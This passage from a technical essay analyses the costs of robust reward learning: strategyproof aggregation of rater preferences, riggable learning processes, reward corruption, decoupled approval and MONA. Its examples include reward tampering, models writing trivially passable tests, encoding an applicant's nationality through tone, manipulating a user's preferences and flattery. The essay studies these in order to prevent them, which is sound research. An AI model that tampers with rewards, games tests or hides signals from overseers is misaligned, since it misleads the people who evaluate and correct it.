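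The verified labels also have to be better than ordinary ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) had an AI model relabel 155,577 human comparisons of chatbot answers, and its labels matched the human ones 68% of the time. People in the small repetition study matched their own earlier choices equally often. So when another source disagrees with a single quick human choice, the developer can't reliably tell whether the source is biased or the person was just inconsistent. To get a label that can be trusted, the developer may have to pay an expert or several careful raters who can't coordinate.

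## Raters who misreport to get the outcome they want

A developer can use trusted labels to catch a rater who gets facts wrong, but nobody can check a rater's report of their own preferences. Someone who mildly prefers formal answers can claim to detest informal ones. Instead of trying to detect such exaggeration, the developer can choose a strategyproof method, under which no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report.

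### Three raters and one number

Suppose three raters decide how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 3 and 7, and each is happier the closer the chatbot comes to their ideal. If the developer takes the mean of honest reports, the setting is 4. The third rater can raise it to 5 by reporting 10. The other two then have a reason to report 0, and once everyone exaggerates, the setting is 3.3 and the reports no longer show anyone's ideal.

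The median of the honest reports is 3. The third rater can't raise it, because any report above 3 leaves the median at 3 and a lower report could only move it further from 7. Similarly, the first rater can't lower it, and the second rater already has their ideal. So nobody gains by lying as long as each rater has only one account. But if the third rater opens two more accounts and reports 7 from all three, the median becomes 7.

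With an even number of raters, the usual median, which averages the two middle reports, is not strategyproof. If the raters' ideal values are 2, 3, 7 and 8, honest reports give a median of 5. The rater who wants 7 can report 10, which makes 3 and 8 the middle reports and raises the result to 5.5. The developer can prevent this by always using the lower middle report or always using the upper one.

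### What truthfulness costs when estimating a mean

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, asked how accurately a strategyproof method can estimate a population's mean opinion. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more raters to be as accurate as the mean, the same increase as when it is used to protect against false data. They then asked whether any other strategyproof method is more accurate than the median.

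The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that a strategyproof method must take a median if it treats all raters alike and never gives a result outside the range of their reports. With n raters, the method takes the median of their n reports and n − 1 numbers, called phantoms, that the developer fixed in advance. Putting half of the phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the reports.

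When opinions are symmetric around their mean, the median is hard to improve on. If the number of raters is odd and the centre of opinion could be anywhere, no strategyproof method has a smaller worst-case error than the median. If the number is even, placing one phantom at any finite value and splitting the rest between the extremes does at least as well as using the lower or upper median. But with thousands of reports, one phantom makes little difference.

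If opinions may be lopsided, the developer can do much better by spreading the phantoms evenly along the scale. In the earlier example, 90 raters scored an answer's harm as 0 and the other 10 scored it as 10, so the mean was 1 and the median 0. With 99 phantoms at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9, the median of the 199 numbers is the tenth phantom, which is 1, the same as the raters' mean. The table compares the two methods for very large samples.

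| Honest opinions | Mean | Median | Evenly spread phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at 0, 10% at 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 51% at 0, 49% at 10 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 51% at 0, 49% at 5 | 2.45 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Bell curve around 3, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |

On this scale, the median can be wrong by up to 5 points. Adding evenly spread phantoms limits the error to 2.5 points in large samples, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no other choice of phantoms has a smaller worst-case error. A developer who insists on truthfulness must therefore accept a possible error of a quarter of the scale, even with unlimited honest raters.

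In the last row, the median does better because evenly spread phantoms pull a narrow cluster of opinions towards the middle of the scale. Caragiannis and colleagues find that the phantoms tend to do better when opinions vary widely, so a rough idea of the spread helps the developer choose between the two. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia (2020) studied a related problem, where raters answer multiple-choice questions, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*. They found that knowing the likely distribution of opinions in advance gave a significant advantage.

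### How one rater can mislead RLHF

Raters who only choose between two answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater whose reward is 0.2 higher for one answer than for the other picks that answer 55% of the time. If they pick it every time, the developer infers a much stronger preference than they have.

In the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues study, each rater has their own weights for the features of an answer, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. One of their examples has two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first rater claims to dislike friendliness as much as they like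 detail, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie also works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

A single rater who misreports can make the group lose almost all of its reward. Suppose ten raters each value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. The true totals are 1 for A and 0.01 for B. If the eleventh rater claims to value B at 1.01, by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody, B wins and the group gets 0.01 instead of 1, a loss of 99%.

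This attack works only because the honest raters care so little that one person can claim to care more than all ten of them combined. If the developer rescaled everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the eleventh rater could not outweigh the others. But rescaling doesn't make the method strategyproof, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that is strategyproof for all possible preferences has a large disadvantage.

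### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The proof relies on a result about elections. Suppose two voters rank four options A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Under the Borda count, an option gets 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, so A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the third voter falsely ranks A last, B wins by 7 to 6. According to work that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite, standard RLHF methods implicitly combine raters' preferences by Borda count.

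The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that other voting systems can't avoid the problem. If a rule picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and lying never pays, then either one voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners or only two options can ever win. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to RLHF as follows:

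1. Take any election with k voters. Treat each option as a possible answer to a single prompt and each voter as a rater. A rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them, their second choice very slightly less, and all the others almost nothing, in the order of their ranking.
2. Run the RLHF method on these raters and declare its chosen answer the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, because the rewards follow the rankings.
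3. By the theorem, the rule either obeys one rater or chooses between two fixed answers.
4. If it obeys one rater, suppose that this rater ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A, which has an average reward of 1/k. B would have given nearly 1.
5. If it chooses between two fixed answers, suppose that all the raters agree that two other answers are the best. The method's choice is then worth almost nothing to anyone.

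In either case the average reward falls short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k, or by an amount arbitrarily close to that. That is 0.9 with ten raters and 0.99 with a hundred. More labels don't help, because the shortfall remains even when the method has exact information about what each rater reports.

The theorem assumes that raters may rank the answers in any order. This assumption fails on the formality scale, because nobody whose ideal is 7 would prefer a setting of 2 to one of 3. That is why the median can be strategyproof there.

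Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. This ratio depends on giving a worthless answer a reward of 0. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the developer could also add 1 to every reward. With ten raters, the method would then get 1.1 out of a possible 2, or 55% instead of 10%. The gap would still be 0.9, which makes it the more meaningful figure as long as each rater's rewards run from 0 to 1.

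### Does choosing at random help?

A developer could pick one of the k raters at random, with equal chances, and train the policy that this rater likes best. Nobody gains by lying, and the expected average reward is at least 1/k, so this method reaches the limit. But suppose that ten raters each have a different favourite policy, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and that all ten value a compromise at 0.99. The random method never picks the compromise, so its average reward is 0.1.

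Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to extend their bound to all methods that involve chance. They assume that any such strategyproof method must be a lottery over rules that either give one rater their favourite or choose between two fixed answers. But the theorem Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) also allows rules that depend on one voter's ballot without always choosing that voter's favourite. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) gives the example of choosing at random among one voter's top few options. A rule that chose between one rater's top two answers with equal probability would pick the compromise half the time, for an average reward of about 0.55.

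This step works with a different example. If each rater has 99 private favourites that they like slightly more than the compromise, a random choice among one rater's top 100 answers picks the compromise only 1% of the time. That rater would have a reason to lie if the compromise got more weight than the answers they rank above it.

The other gap is harder to close. Gibbard assumes that honesty is best for every set of rewards that fits a ranking, but the proof assigns only one set of rewards to each ranking. The difference matters when outcomes are lotteries, because people with the same ranking can prefer different lotteries. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* treats honesty for a limited set of rewards as a separate, weaker requirement. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a 1978 paper by Gibbard on a broader class of schemes. That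 paper may close the gap, but they don't show how. The gap doesn't affect the proof for methods without chance.

The developer may lose nothing by insisting on honesty if raters would otherwise lie. Caragiannis and colleagues invoke the revelation principle, which says that a developer can make a manipulable method truthful by having it replace each rater's honest report with the lie that would serve that rater best. The outcome is the same as if everyone had lied skilfully, at least when a rater's best lie doesn't depend on what others report. The loss is therefore largest when most raters would have been honest anyway.

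### Taking the median of separate reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the impossibility result by restricting the problem. It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels.
2. For each rater, collect all the feature weights that are consistent with their labels, allowing for random error.
3. Pick one set of weights per rater and take the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
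4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

They assume that the developer can raise or lower the average level of any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the raters' median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if that median is negative. Each feature is in effect decided by a separate majority vote, so exaggerating a weight has no effect, and a rater who misreports its sign can only make the outcome worse for themselves.

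This is a strong assumption because real features often conflict. An answer can't be both very short and very thorough, for instance. In the example with detail and friendliness, the assumption would require an answer that scores 0.75 on detail and 0.5 on friendliness. Both raters would be happy with that answer, so neither would have a reason to lie.

Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate each rater's weights. With n labels per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is of order

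κ√(d/n)

where κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. All policies matter here, since a lie could lead to any of them. Suppose a rater slightly prefers longer answers and picks them 52.5% of the time. After 100 comparisons, there is about a 30% chance that the developer infers the opposite preference. The rater can prevent this by always picking the longer answer. Such exaggeration makes the direction of their preference clearer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it doesn't worsen their bound on the group's loss.

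Ignoring constants, the possible gain with ten features and κ = 1 is about 0.1 at 1,000 labels per rater and 0.01 at 100,000. Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce it.

If the raters are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term arises because the median of k raters' weights differs from their mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimating each rater's weights, and it grows with the number of raters unless each of them also provides many more labels. To halve both terms, the developer needs four times as many raters and 64 times as many labels from each, or 256 times as many labels in total.

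The table shows what this means for ten features and κ* = 1, again without constants.

| Size of each term | Raters | Labels per rater, from the bound | Labels per rater, with √d in place of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 64,000 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 16 million | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 |

The third column probably overstates the loss in learning efficiency. The factor k comes from a step in the proof that adds up the errors in all k raters' estimates, but a median can't move further than the largest shift in any of the numbers it is taken from. When the data cover all features equally well, a factor of √d is enough, which gives the last column. If all the raters want the same thing and each gives plenty of labels, estimating the weights equally well takes only about 57% more raters with the median of their estimates than with the mean.

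Even the lower figures require a lot of labels from each rater. The developer can fit a separate model for a rater only if that rater labels at least as many comparisons as the model has features, and reward models built on language models can have thousands of features.

The first term, on the other hand, can be too optimistic. The proof assumes that the median and mean of the raters' weights converge to the same value, which is true only if preferences aren't lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike emojis, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many raters the developer recruits. If emoji use can range from −1 to 1, the method chooses −1, and the average reward stays 0.68 lower than if it had chosen 1.

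### Paying for honest reports

Economists often deal with misreporting through payments. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, argued for accepting an approximately optimal outcome instead, but in RLHF the approximation can be very poor when raters' preferences are unrestricted. In principle, payments can avoid that loss entirely. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each rater the amount by which their report reduces the total value to the others.

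In the example with ten raters and a compromise worth 0.99 to each, the mechanism picks the compromise and charges nobody, because no single rater's honest report changes the outcome. A rater who overstated the value of their private favourite enough to win would gain 0.01 but owe 8.91, the total loss to the other nine.

Honest raters sometimes have to pay too. In the example with detail and friendliness, the second rater's honest report changes the outcome from B to A, which leaves the first rater 0.25 worse off, so the second owes that amount. The developer could pay everyone a fixed fee in advance to compensate. A more basic difficulty is that the charges must be in money, but comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The developer would need to know how many dollars each rater would give up for a better answer, and wealthy raters would tend to have more influence. Kleine Buening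 and colleagues designed their method to work without payments, which they consider often impractical.

Paying raters for honesty also uses up money that could have bought labels. In *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, Schoenebeck derives payment schemes for surveys of people whose costs of taking part are unknown, including one that maximizes the estimate's precision for a fixed budget. To illustrate, a developer with $500,000 could buy 500,000 labels at $1 each. If honest answers required a bonus of 25 cents per label, the same budget would buy 400,000, and standard errors would rise by about 12%.

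A bonus of this kind works better on careless or lazy raters than on raters who care about the outcome. A rater paid by the label may work harder for a few extra cents, but losing those cents won't deter a company that stands to gain $100,000 if a chatbot recommends its product. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model both how much effort raters make and whether they tell the truth.

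### One person and one learner

With only one rater there is no conflict to settle, and the bound of (k − 1)/k is zero. But people may still lie to a system that serves only them if it competes with other people's systems. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two firms, each of which has a software agent that learns how much to produce. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and if both report it honestly, each earns 1/36. If one tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport as well as they can, each earns 1/50, 28% less than if both had been honest.

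In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) studied a system that sets incentives for one person over T rounds while learning a private number that describes them. The person can distort their actions to steer the system's estimate, but doing so leaves them worse off in the short term. If the squared distortions add up to at most about C, the best achievable regret is of order log T or C, whichever is larger, up to a limit of order T. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, so a C smaller than that doesn't change the order of regret.

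The system can achieve this without being given C, unlike a bandit learner facing a strong adversary. This is probably because it gets a new reading of the same number every round, whatever it does, so a few lies can't stop it from collecting evidence.

Güçlü and colleagues also show that a little manipulation can help a badly designed learner. In their example, the private number is 1 or −1, and the learner relies only on its latest reading. Without manipulation, its estimate averages 0.46 times the true number. The person wants the estimate to be three times the true number, so their manipulation at first moves it closer to the truth.

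| Manipulation budget per round | Learner's average regret per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.1457 |
| 0.01 | 0.1546 |

The benefit is at most about 0.3% and disappears once the budget exceeds roughly 0.0012 per round, because the distortions also harm the learner. When the learner's losses depend more on the person's actions, even slight manipulation can hurt. A learner that averages all its readings and corrects for the bias does far better, since its regret per round shrinks towards zero when there is no manipulation.

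## Learners that can influence the answers they receive

A learner can distort its own feedback even if every rater is honest. If it acts while it is still learning, its actions may affect which raters it asks, what they have seen, and what they want by the time they answer. To prevent this, the developer has to change how the system learns, which can make the system slower, less capable or harder to correct later.

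### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues classify learning processes using the example of a child who asks a parent for a career goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what they believe about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
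|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is a rule that gives each candidate goal a probability based on the learner's actions and observations so far. The process is unriggable if the goal the learner ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. In the third row, the child can move the probability of banking from 0% to 100% by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

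Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition:

P(goal | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

The learner's actions can affect how much it finds out about the world, but not which goal is correct in each possible world. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what they both think. If they answer independently, then in one possible world the mother would say banker and the father doctor. In that world the child becomes certain of banking by asking her and certain of medicine by asking him, so the goal is settled by the child's choice rather than by any fact about the world. The child can't tell in advance which choice leads to which goal.

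An unriggable learning process can still lead a program to do the opposite of what its designers wanted. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and its goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals assigned to heads and tails, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program benefits from the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, it would achieve its original goal in about half its games and its swapped goal in nearly all of them, by losing.

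A riggable learner may even accept less reward under every candidate goal. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever goal is right. Asking the father would then be better by 1 under either goal. The child still asks the mother, because banking would give a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 and medicine would give only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of loss for some choice of candidate goals, while an unriggable one never does.

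An uninfluenceable target can still be wrong, however. Armstrong and colleagues show how to construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour but sometimes has very odd goals. A program that deliberately loses at chess could therefore be pursuing a fixed target that its designers specified badly.

### What protection costs in a small simulated world

Armstrong and colleagues tested two learners on a small grid. Money is one square north of the starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The influenceable learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The uninfluenceable learner's goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her, and the researchers treat her answer as correct.

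| What the learner believes | Influenceable learner: reward it expects | Influenceable learner: true reward | Uninfluenceable learner: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents answer independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

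In the first row, asking the father and then collecting the object that matches his answer takes three moves and gives a reward of 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. Going to the mother takes five moves and gives an average of 5.0, so the influenceable learner asks the father. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the learner then collects the wrong object and earns −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

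The uninfluenceable learner loses 0.2, or about 4% of 5.2, by walking farther. This is a real loss only when the father's answer would have been right. If the parents always agreed but the learner didn't know it, it would lose the 0.2 guarding against a disagreement that never happens. A learner that knows how often they agree can reduce this loss by treating the father's answer as evidence of what the mother would say. With these rewards, asking him is the better choice if they agree more than about 96% of the time.

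In the last two rows, the influenceable learner wastes reward because its goal changes only when it hears an answer. It walks to the mother even though it knows she will say banker, because banking would not otherwise become its goal. When both parents would say doctor, it avoids asking and heads for the money.

The loss from resisting manipulation depends on how hard it is to consult the chosen authority. If the experiment had counted the father's answer as correct, both learners would have asked him in the first row and earned 5.2.

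### Fixing the target in advance

The uninfluenceable learner on the grid uses a general method called the counterfactual construction, which defines the goal by what would have happened if the learner had followed some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of a goal written in an envelope. If a learner is told to pursue the goal that someone will write there in an hour, it can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the learner never been switched on, because its own note is not evidence of what that person would have written.

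The drawback is that the learner has to find out about events that didn't happen. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) mention a question-answering system based on a similar idea. The system never trains on an answer that its human supervisor has seen. If the developer hides 1% of the answers, collecting 10,000 training examples takes a million questions, 10,000 of which go unanswered.

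The designers must also settle the target in advance, which is a less visible drawback. Suppose they realise a year later that the father knows far more about careers than the mother. If the learner's goal is what the mother would have said, it will treat their correction, at best, as evidence about her answer. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". They suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. The designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the learner can't satisfy them in an unintended way.

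A fixed target can also prevent people from changing their minds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but once he believed in the conspiracies, he would rate each further exposure to them at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it can act for more than two steps, while a system that maximises ratings based on his initial preferences will leave him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the second system learns his preferences, that system will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

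"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either allows influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. Some of the loss from giving the learner a fixed target may therefore be unavoidable, because people do not always have one set of preferences for the system to find.

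### When the learner can corrupt the signal

Even if the target is fixed, the learner may interfere with its readings of the target. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any kind of corruption is possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each world with one where the true rewards are reversed. Suppose baking cakes has a true reward of 1 and standing in the shower has 0 in one world, and the reverse holds in the other. Corruption can make the sensor readings identical in both worlds, so the robot behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards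 in the two worlds then add up to 1 per step, so it averages at most 0.5 in at least one of them. A robot that knew which world it was in would get 1 per step.

Everitt and colleagues also consider environments where high rewards are plentiful and at most two states (situations the robot can be in) give false readings. Even with so little corruption, a learner can lose 0.99 per step for as long as it runs if there are 100 states that might be corrupt. This is true even of a learner that knows some readings are false and tries to maximise the expected true reward, because it can't tell which ones are false.

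The problem is that the robot observes the reward for standing in the shower only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner can get information about one state while it is in another, for example from stories or a supervisor's evaluation. If at most q states corrupt what the learner observes there, it can establish the true reward of any state in one of two ways:

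- observe it from a state known to be safe
- observe it from more than 2q different states and take a majority vote

With q = 2, five observations are enough, since at most two can be false. The learner can then find all the true rewards in finite time, and its average regret falls to zero. Decoupling requires extra observations, five per state instead of one in this example, but without it the loss can be permanent.

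The proven limit on learning time is much worse. For ten states, two actions and an average of at most three steps between any two states, it is 768,000 steps, although the learner needs to make only 100 different observations. The limit is probably this high only because the proof uses a learner that moves at random until it has observed every state from every other.

The majority vote also assumes that false readings depend on where the learner is, not on what it is asking about. If the supervisor wrongly believes that robots belong in showers, all five observations will give the same wrong answer.

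Everitt and colleagues also study quantilisation, in which the learner chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 100 states have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two of the worst falsely appear to be the best. A learner that picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least 0.8 is choosing from about 20 genuine ones and the two false ones, so it picks a false one about 9% of the time. Its average true reward is about 0.82, whereas a learner that always chose the highest reading would get almost nothing. If every reading is accurate, the random choice averages about 0.9 instead of 1, and more data doesn't remove this loss of 0.1.

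### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues apply decoupling to learning from approval, in which a supervisor scores an action by how good it seems overall, including its later consequences. In each round, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Because the two actions are drawn independently, an action that tampers with the scoring doesn't specifically raise its own score.

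Suppose there are two actions, working and tampering, with true scores of 1 and 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives in that round. A learner that gets feedback on the action it takes sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A learner that uses decoupled approval and initially tampers half the time receives an average bonus of 5 whichever action it asks about. Working therefore scores 6 on average and tampering 5, which matches the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with decoupled approval, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering whenever tampering adds the same amount to every answer.

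The tampering still adds noise. In the example, each score has a 50% chance of being raised by 10 points, which gives it a standard deviation of 5. Estimating the difference between the two actions with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 400 questions, split evenly, while two would be enough without tampering. The noise shrinks as the learner tampers less, and if it tampers only 1% of the time, about 16 questions are enough. If tampering is impossible, each answer is as informative as in ordinary approval training, so decoupling requires no extra labels.

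But the labels may be harder to give, because the supervisor has to judge an action the learner didn't take, without seeing what it would have led to. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty but did not measure it, because their supervisor was a program.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the learner collects apples. The learner receives feedback through blocks whose distance apart encodes the score, so it can change the score by moving them.

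| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with rewards that can't be altered | 6% | 14.8 |

A learner trained with decoupled approval earned about 7% less than one with secure rewards. Decoupling doesn't seem to be the cause, because a learner given approval for the action it took did no better. The figures are averages of only two runs, and rewards differed between runs by up to about 1 point. The 7% also doesn't include the effort of obtaining accurate approval, since the supervising program got its scores from the learner trained with secure rewards. A developer without such rewards would need another source.

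The experiment doesn't show whether decoupling slows training, because Uesato and colleagues compared the learners only at the end. They describe their algorithms as data inefficient, and the approval methods trained for roughly 100 million steps. A person could never answer that many questions, so the developer would need a model that predicts the supervisor's approval, and the learner might exploit that model's errors.

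The guarantee also fails for actions that raise only their own scores. In the example with two actions, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the question is about tampering. A learner that tampers half the time then receives an average score of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, and learns to tamper more. If it starts out tampering less than 10% of the time, the average for tampering is below 1 and it learns to stop. A realistic case would be a chatbot that persuades people that flattery is good for them, which would raise the scores of flattering answers in particular.

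### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn to spend one step setting up a false reward in the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive with myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the method that gives the paper its name. At each step, the system is trained to maximise only

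immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on hidden, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the protection needed no extra labels in this experiment.

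In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve each loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality. Its score was lower than with ordinary training because ordinary training used information the designers had ruled out.

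MONA can also give up performance that the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. If the overseer correctly estimates what an expert would achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. For example, if the expert earns 80 out of a possible 100, MONA loses at most 20. If the overseer instead perfectly estimates what the best policy would achieve, MONA loses nothing.

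Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often surprising strategies are good. Suppose MONA learns an approved strategy worth 0.6, while ordinary training finds a surprising one that earns a higher reward. The surprising strategy's true value is 0.9 if it is a real discovery and 0.1 if it exploits a flaw in the reward. MONA's result is then 0.3 worse in the first case and 0.5 better in the second, so MONA does better on average if fewer than 62.5% of such strategies are real discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most false rewards.

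A developer can recover some performance by letting the system optimise over several steps instead of one. In a grid world where a system could block a camera and collect a reward twice, longer horizons made good performance more likely when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but they also made cheating more likely. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon only partly reduces the incentive to influence people and can create new incentives.

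Letting the overseer see outcomes would make the estimates more accurate, but it can undo the protection. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the first model learned to signal nationality to the second. MONA also does not prevent manipulation within a single step. A flattering answer that wins immediate approval, as in the GPT-4o case, would still receive full reward.

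The loss of learning efficiency is likely to be larger when the overseer is itself a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the grid world with the camera.

| Training method | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

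The first two rows come from the original project's published data, which used runs of about a million steps. Heath's best run with a learned overseer lasted only 1,536 steps, so the drop from 99.9% to 11.9% may mostly reflect too little training. That may also explain the absence of cheating, since a system that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained the overseer on examples labelled as cheating or intended behaviour, an advantage that a real overseer might lack. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating.

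## Measured costs in language models trained on human feedback

Experiments on language models can test these predictions, but few measure the premium directly. To do so, researchers would have to train a protected and an unprotected model on labels known to be correct, then compare the two. Most studies instead use public datasets as published, which contain an unknown number of mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of chatbot conversations, only 56.1% of the time. A protected method may do well on such data by correcting existing mistakes, which would hide any premium.

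### How quickly false labels lower performance

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. A larger model supplied the correct labels, so they could control how many labels were false. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the larger model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

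When fewer than 30% of labels were false, adding another 10 percentage points of false labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half the time with 45% false labels, but less than half with 50%.

This acceleration fits the theory, in which random flips at a rate η multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². Raising η from 10% to 20% multiplies that number by 1.8, while raising it from 35% to 45% multiplies it by 9.

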